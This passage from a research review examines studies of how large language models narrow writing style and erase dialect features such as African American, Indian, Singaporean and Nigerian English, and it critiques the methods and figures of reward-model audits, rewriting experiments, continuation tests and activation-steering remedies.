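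Sampling temperature seems to matter less than the arithmetic suggests. Milička and colleagues found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1. Rios-Sialer cites evidence that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty. If tuning has already made a form very rare, raising the temperature brings little of it back.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fix the loss of diversity on their own, but the change they tested was suppressing the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Changing the prompt may do more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased the diversity of answers, but they measured diversity with embeddings, so their result doesn't show that prompting can recover a lost dialect.

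### Reward models and African American English

If a reward model gives lower scores to a dialect, preference tuning will teach the LLM to avoid it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this bias against AAE. They took 1,843 prompts in mainstream English, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted the prompts and answers to AAE using rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation.

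On average, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave a refusal the higher score in the original version, but in AAE it gave the higher score to an answer that included a PIN.

All 17 also scored the mainstream version of an answer 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations higher than its AAE version. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, so tuning an LLM with these scores would reward it for answering AAE speakers in SAE.

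The results changed when people wrote the texts. Mire and colleagues tested reward models on 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, and human translations of them into mainstream English. Six models preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the AAE versions and two showed no clear preference. The earlier results may therefore reflect, at least in part, a penalty for the converter's unnatural text. AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated the naturalness of the converter's pronunciation spellings at only 3 out of 5. But the tweets came without prompts and don't resemble the chat answers that reward models normally score, so this test doesn't rule out a bias against AAE in ordinary use.

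The experiment also did not include training an LLM on these scores to see whether its AAE disappeared. It is also not obvious that an LLM should always answer in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used SAE.

### Resemblance to college applicants

When an LLM writes from scratch, its text may resemble some groups of writers more than others. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, tested this with essays from 59,723 people who applied to the University of California before ChatGPT existed. They counted pronouns, articles and other kinds of words in each essay, and trained classifiers to predict facts about the applicant from 89 such features. They then gave the same essay questions to four LLMs, all now old, and ran the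 classifiers on the essays the LLMs wrote.

| | Real applicants | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with a college degree | 51% | 90% | 77% | 88% | 74% |
| Private school | 14% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 84% |
| Lower half of school grades | 50% | 86% | 50% | 93% | 61% |

The classifiers assigned 74 to 90 per cent of the LLMs' essays to applicants with a college-educated parent. But three of the four models landed mostly in the lower half for grades, which complicates the idea that LLMs write like privileged students. The classifiers were only moderately accurate on real applicants, and they had to choose one of two labels even for an essay unlike any applicant's. The percentages therefore show which label the classifiers chose, but not that a reader would think a college graduate's child had written the essays.

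Essays can resemble one group's writing and still differ from each other, but Sourati and colleagues report that an earlier study by Alvero and others also found less variation within groups in LLM-written essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examines what happens to real applicants who submit such essays.

Telling an LLM whom to write as seems to make little difference. According to Alvero and colleagues, Lee and colleagues added details such as parental education, ethnicity and gender to the prompts in another study of admissions essays and got much the same results. But a label like "first-generation student" does not describe how such students write, so examples of their essays might work better.

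### Imitating students from examples

For *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, a report from the testing organisation ETS, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five school essays as examples. The essays in each set had the same score and were all by students of one racial or ethnic group. The models had to infer the group and then write new essays in its style. The researchers wanted to add these essays to the training material for automated essay scoring (AES), because some groups had written few of the originals.

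Each model could have produced up to 14,400 essays, but missing separators, invented titles and truncated texts reduced the total to about 5,000 for GPT-4 and 5,500 for GPT-4o. Each model named the right group for only about a third of these essays, compared with the fifth expected from random guessing among the five groups. GPT-4 tended to answer "Asian" and GPT-4o "White", regardless of which group's essays it had seen.

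These errors are weak evidence about dialect. Race is a poor guide to how a student writes. A classifier that Badola and colleagues trained to predict race from students' writing was right only 52.5 per cent of the time, against about 44 per cent for always answering "White". The prompt also instructed the models to avoid informal language and keep a formal tone, which would discourage many dialect features even if a model had recognised them.

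Badola and colleagues then trained a small scoring model on 10,875 student essays, with and without synthetic essays for the four groups other than White students. Without the synthetic essays, the model scored every group higher than human graders did, by about 0.15 standard deviations overall. With them, the overall difference shrank to between −0.01 and 0.06, depending on which synthetic essays they used. Agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, barely changed from 0.826. The highest agreement, 0.833, came from adding synthetic essays for which GPT-4o had named the wrong group.

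Badola and colleagues cannot explain the improvement, but the wider spread of scores is a more likely cause than the imitation of the groups' styles. The students' own scores clustered around 3, whereas the researchers requested equal numbers of synthetic essays at all six score levels, which gave the scoring model more examples of very good and very bad work. Imitation probably mattered little, because scores for White students also became more accurate even though none of the added essays imitated their writing.

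The gap between groups did not shrink either. The most and least generously scored groups were about 0.03 standard deviations apart before the change and between 0.03 and 0.07 apart afterwards. Differences this small could be due to chance, since the test set included only 98 essays by Asian students and 106 by students in the "Others" category.

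## Rewriting experiments on individual style and author traits

An LLM that writes in a narrow style from scratch might still leave most of a good draft unchanged. Researchers test this by having an LLM improve texts written before ChatGPT's release, then comparing the versions. Author and topic stay the same, so any difference comes from the rewriting. Writers in these experiments can't reject changes, but even writers who try to restore their own style may only partly succeed. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, people edited LLM drafts to sound like themselves, and the results were still closer to the LLM's style than to their own.

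Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) used this design to test whether rewriting makes texts more alike, and whether the rewritten texts still carry traces of their writers' age, politics and personality.

### Variation between texts

They took 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 research abstracts from arXiv, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite each one. One prompt told the model to rephrase the text. The other, the "grammar" prompt, asked for the best syntax and grammar and any other necessary revisions, which allows much more than correcting mistakes. The table shows how much the texts' complexity scores varied after rewriting. Each score is the average of four vocabulary features and one grammatical feature.

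| Model and prompt | Abstracts (0.0090 before) | Stories (0.0091 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3, grammar | **0.0111** | 0.0069 |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, by 16 to about 50 per cent. All the falls were statistically significant except the one for stories that Gemini rephrased. In the twelfth case, abstracts rewritten by Llama 3 with the grammar prompt, variance rose by 23 per cent. This rise was just short of significance on Levene's test (p = 0.066), but a confidence interval from repeated resampling of the texts suggests that it is real.

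The supplement repeats the test on student essays, Facebook posts, speeches in Congress and written reactions to news stories, and it contains more exceptions. Variance fell in 19 of 24 cases, 13 of them significantly. It fell most in the speeches, from 0.0197 to 0.0083 when Gemini rephrased them. But the variance of the Facebook posts rose from 0.0092 to 0.0106 when GPT-3.5 was asked to make them read more naturally, and rose by almost the same amount when it was asked for plain language. A fall is by far the most common result, but these figures show that the narrowing sometimes depends on the exact prompt, contrary to what Sourati and colleagues conclude.

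Several features in the score also depend on text length. If an LLM lengthens short texts and shortens long ones, the scores may converge for that reason alone.

Each figure also comes from applying one model and one prompt to every text, whereas real users choose different models and prompts. In one of the paper's examples, a story's narrator is strapped to a chair but can still twist from side to side. The plain-language prompt produced "I could still turn my body", and the academic prompt produced "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". If some writers used one prompt and some used the other, their texts would keep some variation that these figures leave out.

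### Guessing the author's traits

For the second experiment, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits were already known. They studied age, gender and party in speeches by 710 members of Congress, and personality in 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays by students who had filled in a questionnaire. For moral values they used Facebook posts, and for empathy they used only 57 people's reactions to news stories. The classifiers chose among four groups for age and between two labels for each other trait, such as high or low empathy.

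The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on the original texts and kept those that did better than chance. They then compared their performance on unseen originals and on LLM rewrites of the same texts. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a classifier's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over chance that was lost on the rewrites.

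| Trait | Originals | Rewritten | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers were only moderately good at guessing traits from the original speeches. With the rewritten speeches, they could barely guess age, but they kept at least half of their advantage for most other traits. One trait, how much authors value caring for others, became easier to guess, with the F1 score rising from 0.619 to 0.648. Sourati and colleagues suggest that training LLMs to be helpful and harmless may preserve or strengthen caring language.

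After the LLMs rewrote the texts, the classifiers' errors also shifted strongly towards labelling authors as older and Democratic, and slightly towards labelling them as male and less empathic. The classifiers overestimated how agreeable and caring authors were, too. It is hard to imagine one person who is both less empathic and more caring, so these labels probably don't describe a single character whose style the LLMs impose on everyone.

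### Lost signal or unfamiliar text

The classifiers had learned only from original texts, so their lower scores do not necessarily mean that the differences between groups had disappeared. A shift in everyone's style could also mislead a classifier, as figures in the supplement show. In the original speeches, words about social life and other people made up 7.51 per cent of men's words and 8.26 per cent of women's. A simple classifier might therefore label anyone below 7.9 per cent a man. After GPT-3.5 rephrased the speeches, the averages were 6.14 per cent for men and 6.69 for women. That classifier would now label the average woman a man, although women still used more of these words than men. A new cut-off at about 6.4 per cent would work almost as well as the old one.

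This shows that a shift shared by everyone can produce errors in one direction, including the error towards "male", without removing the difference between the groups. The real classifiers used many cues at once, so this doesn't establish how much of their loss has the same cause.

Researchers could test whether the gender signal survives in another form by training new classifiers on rewritten texts and testing them on other rewritten texts. If the F1 score for gender returned to about 0.69, the signal would have survived. If it stayed near 0.62, some of the signal would probably be gone. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports this test.

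The distinction matters little to someone who already relies on such a classifier. A psychologist who uses one to study old and new texts together will misjudge the rewritten texts either way. The distinction does matter for the claim that rewriting erases a group's distinctive traits, because the experiment shows only that existing classifiers get worse at detecting them.

The speeches are also an unusual test of age and gender. The records go back to 1873, and updating a nineteenth-century speech is quite different from polishing an email. Members of Congress often have speechwriters, so some of the traces of age and gender may never have been the speaker's own.

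### Links between words and traits

In their third study, Sourati and colleagues avoided the problem of unfamiliar text. They counted words from standard psychological dictionaries and measured how the counts were related to authors' traits, both in the original texts and in the rewritten ones. The table shows some of the paper's main examples. The gender rows give the difference between men and women in standard deviations, and a negative number means that men used fewer of the words. The other rows are correlations.

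| Trait and type of word | Original | Rewritten | Paper's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism, negative emotion | 0.190 | 0.199 | Survived |
| Concern for purity, religion | 0.206 | 0.211 | Survived |
| Gender, social words | −0.36 | −0.28 | Survived |
| Gender, negative emotion | −0.25 | −0.09 | Lost |
| Age, the future | −0.09 | −0.04 | Lost |
| Extraversion, pronouns | 0.064 | 0.055 | Lost |
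| Loyalty, friends | 0.075 | 0.060 | Lost |

Some of these links weakened. Women in Congress used more negative-emotion words than men, but most of that difference disappeared after rewriting. The link between openness and long words also lost statistical significance in five of the six combinations of model and prompt, and fell to about zero when GPT-3.5 rephrased the essays.

The last two rows are much less convincing. A link counts as lost if it was statistically significant before rewriting but not afterwards, and a small change can be enough to make it non-significant. For example, extraverts used slightly more pronouns than introverts in both versions, and the correlation fell by less than 0.01.

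The reported loss of the link between loyalty and words about friends may also be an error. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.042 to 0.107 for the correlation in the original texts and −0.005 to 0.115 for the correlation in the rewritten texts. The second interval is nearly twice as wide, although the number of texts is almost the same. If it were as wide as the first, it would run from about 0.03 to 0.09 and exclude zero, which suggests that the link survived.

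Other links grew stronger. Older members of Congress used slightly fewer words such as "if" and "know", with a correlation of −0.06 in the original speeches and between −0.08 and −0.15 in the six sets of rewrites. Changes this small could be chance, but the link doesn't seem to have weakened, even though the classifiers did worst on age. At least some information about age seems to have remained in the rewritten speeches in a form the classifiers could not use.

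All the links are weak. Even a correlation of 0.2 means the words account for about 4 per cent of the variation in a trait. No reader could judge someone's personality from one such cue, and losing one would change little for any individual writer. The losses matter more to researchers, who look for small patterns across thousands of texts.

### Human and LLM revisions of the same essays

GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro were all released by spring 2024, and newer models may edit differently. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) ran a similar rewriting test with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but used classifiers to identify writers' first languages. Two other studies used later models and measured style in other ways.

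Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared LLM revisions with human ones in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (earlier titled *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*), because any revision changes a text, even one by its author. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

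The LLMs changed the essays much more than the students had. When told simply to revise the essay, they cut the share of pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased the share of adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. The students' own revisions usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. On a measure of vocabulary change, most students scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku, whose revisions changed the meaning least of the three LLMs, averaged 0.48.

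The loss of pronouns matches much of what Sourati and colleagues found with older models. GPT-3.5 reduced pronouns in student essays, speeches and reactions to news, but increased them in Facebook posts. Newer models therefore don't clearly alter writing less than older ones, although the sizes of the changes are hard to compare because the texts and prompts differed.

The students' revisions are not a perfect standard. Students may make small changes because they are short of time or think the essay is good enough, rather than to protect their voice. A professional editor with the same expert comments might also have changed more than they did.

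Abdulhai and colleagues also plotted an embedding of each essay in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The LLMs' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into an area that contained no human essay. The researchers describe this as homogenisation, but moving in the same direction makes the essays more alike only if those that start further from that area move further.

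### Meaning and the instructions

The two research teams disagree about whether rewriting preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues report that it does, citing an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original for 87 per cent of their rewrites. Four of the paper's authors also compared 20 pairs of stories and rated their similarity at an average of 2.97 out of 3. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that LLMs change meaning even when asked only to correct grammar.

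In one of their examples, a student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. It also dropped the cautious "perhaps". A similarity score could easily be high despite such a reversal, because the two sentences share a topic and most of their ideas.

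But much of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions. In the main experiment, the LLMs received the expert's comments along with the request to correct grammar. Those comments could concern the essay's claims, evidence and reasoning, and following them would require changing the content. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the comments out, grammar edits changed the essays much less. On one measure, GPT-5-mini's average shift in meaning was 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them.

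Their "minimal" edits are misleading in a similar way. The paper describes them as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt in its appendix tells the LLM to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. One would expect large changes from that prompt, so they are poor evidence that LLMs ignore a request to leave a text mostly alone.

### Prompts that increase variation

In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the instructions. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities and the US Electoral College using three different prompts. The first was only to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and improve the links between paragraphs. The third allowed any kind of rewrite. GPT-5 then scored all the essays, mostly from 1 to 5, for features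 such as cohesion and depth of argument.

The variance in cohesion, meaning how clearly sentences and paragraphs connect, fell by 68 to 78 per cent, depending on the prompt. Under the simple prompt, the average cohesion score rose from 2.09 to 4.07 for the least cohesive third of the essays and from 3.49 to 4.12 for the most cohesive third. The variance in structural originality, or how far an essay departs from a standard outline, fell by 29 to 52 per cent.

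The number and integration of viewpoints, however, became more varied under every prompt, as did the movement between general claims and examples. The second result depended on the topic, with variation rising in the essays about cities but falling slightly in those about the Electoral College. Variance in depth of argument fell by about half with the simple and free prompts, but rose by 89 per cent when the prompt asked for a stronger argument and counterarguments.

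Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not built into it. This seems to contradict the claim by Sourati and colleagues that the effect persists across prompts. But all twelve prompts in the earlier study asked for a general change in wording or style, while the prompt that increased variation asked for new content. Even that prompt did not prevent the loss of variation in cohesion and originality. The two studies also measured different things, since the depth of an argument depends mostly on ideas and is a poor measure of a writer's vocabulary or grammar.

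GPT-5 scored essays written by a smaller model from the same family, and Inoshita and colleagues did not check its scores against human ones. Part of the convergence in cohesion may also come from the scale. If GPT-5 gives a 4 to almost any well-organised essay, its scores will not show differences that a teacher would notice.

More variation also doesn't mean that more of each student's own thinking survived. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write another 1,375 essays without seeing any student's draft. The standard deviation of their scores for depth of argument was 0.35, compared with 0.27 for the students' originals and 0.37 for the rewrites with counterarguments, so the LLM can produce almost all of that variation without the students' drafts.

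## Rewriting and continuation experiments on dialects and regional Englishes

When LLMs make a collection of texts more uniform, dialect writing may lose more of its distinctive features than other writing does, or it may lose very few. A general measure of style can't show which happens, so researchers look for the features of a particular variety. Some have LLMs rewrite texts and count the features that remain. Others give an LLM the beginning of a text in a dialect and check whether it continues in that dialect.

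### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Navneet and colleagues collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 601 were Indian, 261 Singaporean, 89 Nigerian and 539 American. Five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rewrote every text under three prompts. The baseline prompt asked for a more professional and grammatically correct text, and the neutral prompt asked for better clarity and grammar. The preservation prompt added a request to keep the text's cultural voice and regional expressions.

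The researchers scored the rewrites with their Identity Erasure Rate, the share of a text's listed dialect markers that the rewrite removes. The table shows how many markers the rewrites removed under the baseline prompt, across all five models.

| Type of marker | Examples | Markers in the texts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "kindly", "lah" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "discuss about" | 166 | 56.3% |
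| Vocabulary | "prepone" (move to an earlier time) | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | | 624 | 53.1% |

Navneet and colleagues had predicted this order. A polite form adds little to the literal content of a message, so a model can simply drop it, but a model that drops "prepone" needs another way to express that the meeting is now earlier. The prompt probably contributed too, since its instructions to write professionally could lead a model to change polite formulas, and its instructions to use correct grammar could lead it to change "discuss about".

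The study also does not report how often the models replaced ordinary phrases. If they replaced "could you please" in American emails as often as "kindly" in Indian ones, they were rewriting everything heavily rather than targeting dialect. Indian English would still lose its markers, but a lighter edit might preserve them.

### Why the average is so much lower

The paper's main figure is a mean erasure rate of 10.3 per cent across all models and prompts, or 11.6 per cent for the baseline prompt. The difference from 53 per cent seems to come from texts that had no markers to erase.

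The 1,490 texts contain only 624 markers, or 0.42 per text. Even without the American texts, 951 texts remain, so at least 327 of those had no markers, although the paper describes selecting texts with at least one. The paper also states that it excludes texts without markers from the mean, because calculating their rate would require dividing by zero. But its statistical comparison of the models has 4 and 7,445 degrees of freedom, which implies 7,450 rewrites, or all 1,490 texts for each of five models. The paper therefore appears to have counted the unmarked texts as zeros in the average. If about 325 texts held all the markers and lost 53 per cent of them, the mean over the whole collection would be 11.6 per cent, as the paper reports.

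The 53 per cent figure is the better estimate of a marker's chance of disappearing, because adding more American emails would lower the mean further without changing how any model treats Indian English.

The comparison between models needs the same correction. Mean erasure under the baseline prompt ranged from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. If unmarked texts diluted both figures equally, Mistral removed roughly nine markers in ten and Qwen3 about one in six. Qwen3's result is a little suspicious because its rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals (0.59 on the embedding measure, against 0.86 for Mistral). Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the paper doesn't mention removing that reasoning from the rewrites. If it was left in and quoted the original, it would have preserved the markers and lowered the similarity.

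### Prompts and decoding that keep the markers

The preservation prompt cut the mean erasure rate from 11.6 to 8.2 per cent, a reduction of 29 per cent. The neutral prompt, which neither mentions culture nor asks for professional writing, cut it by 19 per cent. So the models achieved about two thirds of the improvement without being asked to preserve a dialect. If the preservation prompt reduced the per-marker rate by the same proportion, the models would still remove about 38 per cent of markers.

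*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports a similar limit for personal narratives. It measured the average shift in 13 features of style, such as contractions and sentence length, when three models rewrote the texts. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the shift by 32 per cent, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations, which is still a large change. Two of the models also overcorrected, adding a few contractions instead of removing them as they had without the request.

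A marker can also stay in the text but lose its function, which Navneet and colleagues call false preservation. With Mistral, false preservation rose from 8 per cent under the baseline prompt to 23 per cent under the preservation prompt, so part of the measured gain comes from markers that the researchers themselves say have lost their function. This figure is hard to interpret because in their example "Kindly do X" is unchanged, and only a reader who knows Indian English could tell whether the rest of the email still supports the respectful sense.

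The researchers compared their marker counts with existing annotated texts and with the judgements of another LLM, which agreed with the counts 89 per cent of the time. This helps to confirm that the markers disappeared. But the researchers did not ask speakers of the three varieties to judge the rewrites, so the study does not show whether anyone would mind losing the markers. Writers also had no chance to reject changes, whereas Indian writers in a randomised trial of AI suggestions did.

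Two further remedies change how the model produces its text. In constrained decoding, the researchers tagged the markers in 200 texts and made the model favour copying them, which reduced erasure by 47 per cent and barely affected similarity in meaning. In reranking, the model wrote five versions and a program chose the one with the best balance of similarity and surviving markers, which reduced erasure by 31 per cent. Both methods can protect only features that are on a list, and the researchers used the same list to measure the methods' success.

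### Continuing African American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines how models handle text in AAE. The researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, translate 17,495 tweets into SAE. The tweets came from a collection that identifies African American accounts by location and network. Excluding 16 failed translations left 17,479 tweets, and three AAE speakers checked a sample of 2,000.

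The researchers then split each tweet and its translation into an opening and an ending. One opening is "But I ain't doing no dishes", with the endings "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". They tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. A model "prefers" an ending if it gives that ending a higher probability, or selects it when asked which one fits better.

For each tweet, the log-probability score starts from two differences. The first is the model's preference for the matching ending after an SAE opening, and the second is the same preference after an AAE opening:

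b(SAE) = log P(SAE ending | SAE opening) − log P(AAE ending | SAE opening)

b(AAE) = log P(AAE ending | AAE opening) − log P(SAE ending | AAE opening)

The score is the average of b(SAE) − b(AAE) over all tweets. In an invented example, the log-probabilities after an SAE opening are −20 for the SAE ending and −50 for the AAE ending, so b(SAE) is 30. After the AAE opening, they are −25 for the SAE ending and −45 for the AAE ending, so b(AAE) is −20 and the score is 50. A model that matched both dialects equally strongly would score zero.

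All six models had positive scores, from about 35 for Llama 3.1 to 89 for Gemma 3. They also had lower perplexity on the SAE endings, even after AAE openings. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. It is more direct evidence than the scores that the models prefer SAE after an AAE opening, because a model that matched the dialect both times could still have a positive score. For example, differences of 50 and 10 would give a score of 40.

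The results were more mixed when the models had to choose an ending. After an AAE opening, four of the six chose the SAE ending more than half the time, ranging from 55 per cent for Llama 3.1 to 70 per cent for Phi-3. A version of DeepSeek-R1 chose at random whatever the opening. Gemma 3 chose the AAE ending 63 per cent of the time, even though it had the highest log-probability score.

The choices also depended on where the researchers cut the tweets. Phi-4 chose the AAE ending 40 per cent of the time with the main cutting method and 60 per cent with another. The researchers attribute the difference to cutting the two versions at slightly different places, which can leave the SAE ending with a missing or repeated word where it joins the opening. The log-probability scores hardly changed.

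### Dialect, spelling and the translator's style

Some of the preference may be unrelated to dialect. One tweet in the collection ends "When Im On Hold For less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp", which Gemini translated as "when I'm on hold for less than one minute, it will hang up". The translation corrected stray capitals, a missing apostrophe and two misspellings, none of which belongs to the grammar of AAE. Any model trained mostly on edited text would assign the second version a higher probability. Gemini also wrote all the SAE endings, and LLMs may predict another LLM's prose more easily than a person's.

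To check their translations, the researchers had Gemini turn the SAE versions back into AAE. Comparing the models' probabilities for these back-translations and for the SAE versions would have been a fairer test of AAE against SAE, because Gemini produced both. But the researchers used the back-translations only for checking and for a sentiment test, in which the models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets that kept their label when Gemini translated them back into AAE, 13 to 48 per cent got a different label in SAE, depending on the model.

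The researchers also sorted the tweets by the kind of AAE grammar they contained. In every model, scores were highest for tweets with distinctive clause structure, above all negative concord, where several negatives express a single negation ("ain't nobody"). Markers before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", also had strong effects. Scores were lower, but still positive, for auxiliaries such as "finna" (about to) and for habitual "be".

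This comparison uses different tweets, which may also vary in length, topic and spelling. Changing one feature at a time in the same tweet would show each feature's effect more clearly. Negative concord is also common in many other English dialects, and schools have long taught pupils to avoid it, so the result may reflect a wider bias against double negatives.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) traces bias against dialects such as AAE to both pretraining and the later stages of training. It found that reward models score words exclusive to a dialect favourably when they stand alone but penalise them in context. This fits Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models gave lower scores to AAE versions of chat answers, though that result was weaker for AAE written by people.

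### Steering a model towards the dialect

The AAE audit also tests activation steering, a remedy that changes a model's internal state while it runs and leaves its trained weights unchanged. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input.

The researchers first found a direction that separates the dialects. They ran 7,000 pairs of openings through the model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each opening. At every layer they subtracted the SAE state from the AAE state, averaged the differences and scaled the average to length one. This gives each layer a vector v that points from SAE towards AAE.

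Next they used causal tracing to choose where to apply it. They took 1,200 AAE sentences and added random noise to the model's representation of the words that carry AAE grammar, which disrupts its processing of the dialect. They then restored the original hidden state one layer at a time and measured how far the model moved back towards the AAE ending. They targeted the four layers with the largest effect and gave each a weight w proportional to its effect.

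When the model runs, the program adds the vector to the hidden state of every token in those four layers:

new state = old state + β × w × v

The strength β is the same for all four layers. The researchers chose it for each model on a separate set of tweets, because too much steering worsens performance on SAE. At full strength, Phi-4 chose the matching ending after an SAE opening 68 per cent of the time, down from 89.

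They compared steering with two kinds of prompt and with LoRA fine-tuning, a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of new weights. The few-shot prompt included four solved examples. The table shows how often each model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening in 2,000 test tweets.

| Model | Unchanged | Few-shot prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39% | 45% | 45% | 58% |
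| Phi-3 | 33% | 43% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 30% | 36% | 42% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 44% | 52% | 51% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 | 43% | 48% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 48% | 54% | 65% |

Steering had the largest effect in every model. Choices after SAE openings changed by no more than three percentage points, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests stayed within the margin of error. But the log-probability score fell by only 7 to 21 per cent, so most of the measured preference for SAE remained.

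The other prompt, which had no examples, was a weak comparison because it did not ask the model to continue in the writer's dialect. It told the model to treat the dialects as equivalent and judge only the underlying meaning. The starting values are also puzzling, because Gemma 3 chose AAE 63 per cent of the time in the main audit but only 43 per cent here, before any steering. The researchers caution that the two tests used different sets of tweets, but chance alone would rarely produce a 20-point gap in samples of this size.

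The best evidence for steering comes from text the models wrote themselves. Three AAE speakers from the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73 per cent of cases and the unsteered one in 10 per cent. They flagged 35 per cent of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated AAE, but only 5 per cent of the steered ones. Evidently, the unsteered models often produced poor imitations of AAE rather than just switching to SAE.

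Steering requires access to a model's internals, so people who use a commercial chatbot can't apply it. Developers could, or they could train the model on more dialect text. *DiaLLM* (2026) took the second approach for Australian, Indian and Northern British English, and evaluators reliably recognised the output as dialectal. However, the training method that optimised most strongly for a high dialect score did not produce the text that people judged most dialectal, which suggests that automatic scores alone are not enough to evaluate dialect output.

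### Whether a preference for SAE means editing AAE away

Despite its title, the AAE audit does not include an editing task. Its result might still carry over to editing, because a model also writes an edit one token at a time, and a strong preference for SAE should influence its word choice where the instruction leaves the wording open. But an editing prompt contains the whole original, and copying an existing phrase is much easier than producing a new one in the same dialect. The instruction also matters, since "fix the typos" and "make this professional" call for very different changes.

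A test of free continuation suggests that even a strong preference against African American English (AAE) doesn't eliminate it from models' writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) took 100 passages from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. They gave three model set-ups five turns of each conversation and a one-line summary of what the next speaker would say, without mentioning dialect. Each set-up wrote the next turn 50 times. A classifier looked for five features of AAE grammar, such as leaving out "is" and using habitual "be".

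GPT-4.1 mini used at least one feature in 7.5 per cent of its turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 7.1 per cent, or 5.0 per cent when it reasoned before answering. The real speakers used at least one in 14 per cent of their turns. The models used AAE grammar about half as often as people, or less, but the human figure comes from only 100 turns and could plausibly be between about 8 and 22 per cent. The summaries were also in standard English, which may have made the models more likely to use it.

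The models' AAE was concentrated in a few conversations. Gemini with reasoning produced no detectable AAE in any of its 50 attempts at 63 of the 100 passages, while in a handful of passages the models used it almost every time. The reasoning version of Gemini used AAE features least, even though it was the best of the three at identifying them in the interviews, with an F1 score of 0.91, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it used them so rarely.

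Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving models the same tweets in African American English (AAE) with several instructions, from correcting typos to making the text professional, and counting the AAE features before and after. They would also need to ask the writers which changes they wanted, since Black users have described unwanted corrections as hurtful and also want to choose when a model uses AAE.

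### Replies to dialect speakers and requests for a dialect

Much of the earlier research studied chatbots' replies. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. They counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies. The replies had 78 per cent as many features of Standard American English as the messages, but only 16 per cent as many for Indian English, 13 per cent for Nigerian English, and 3 per cent each for African American English and Singaporean English.

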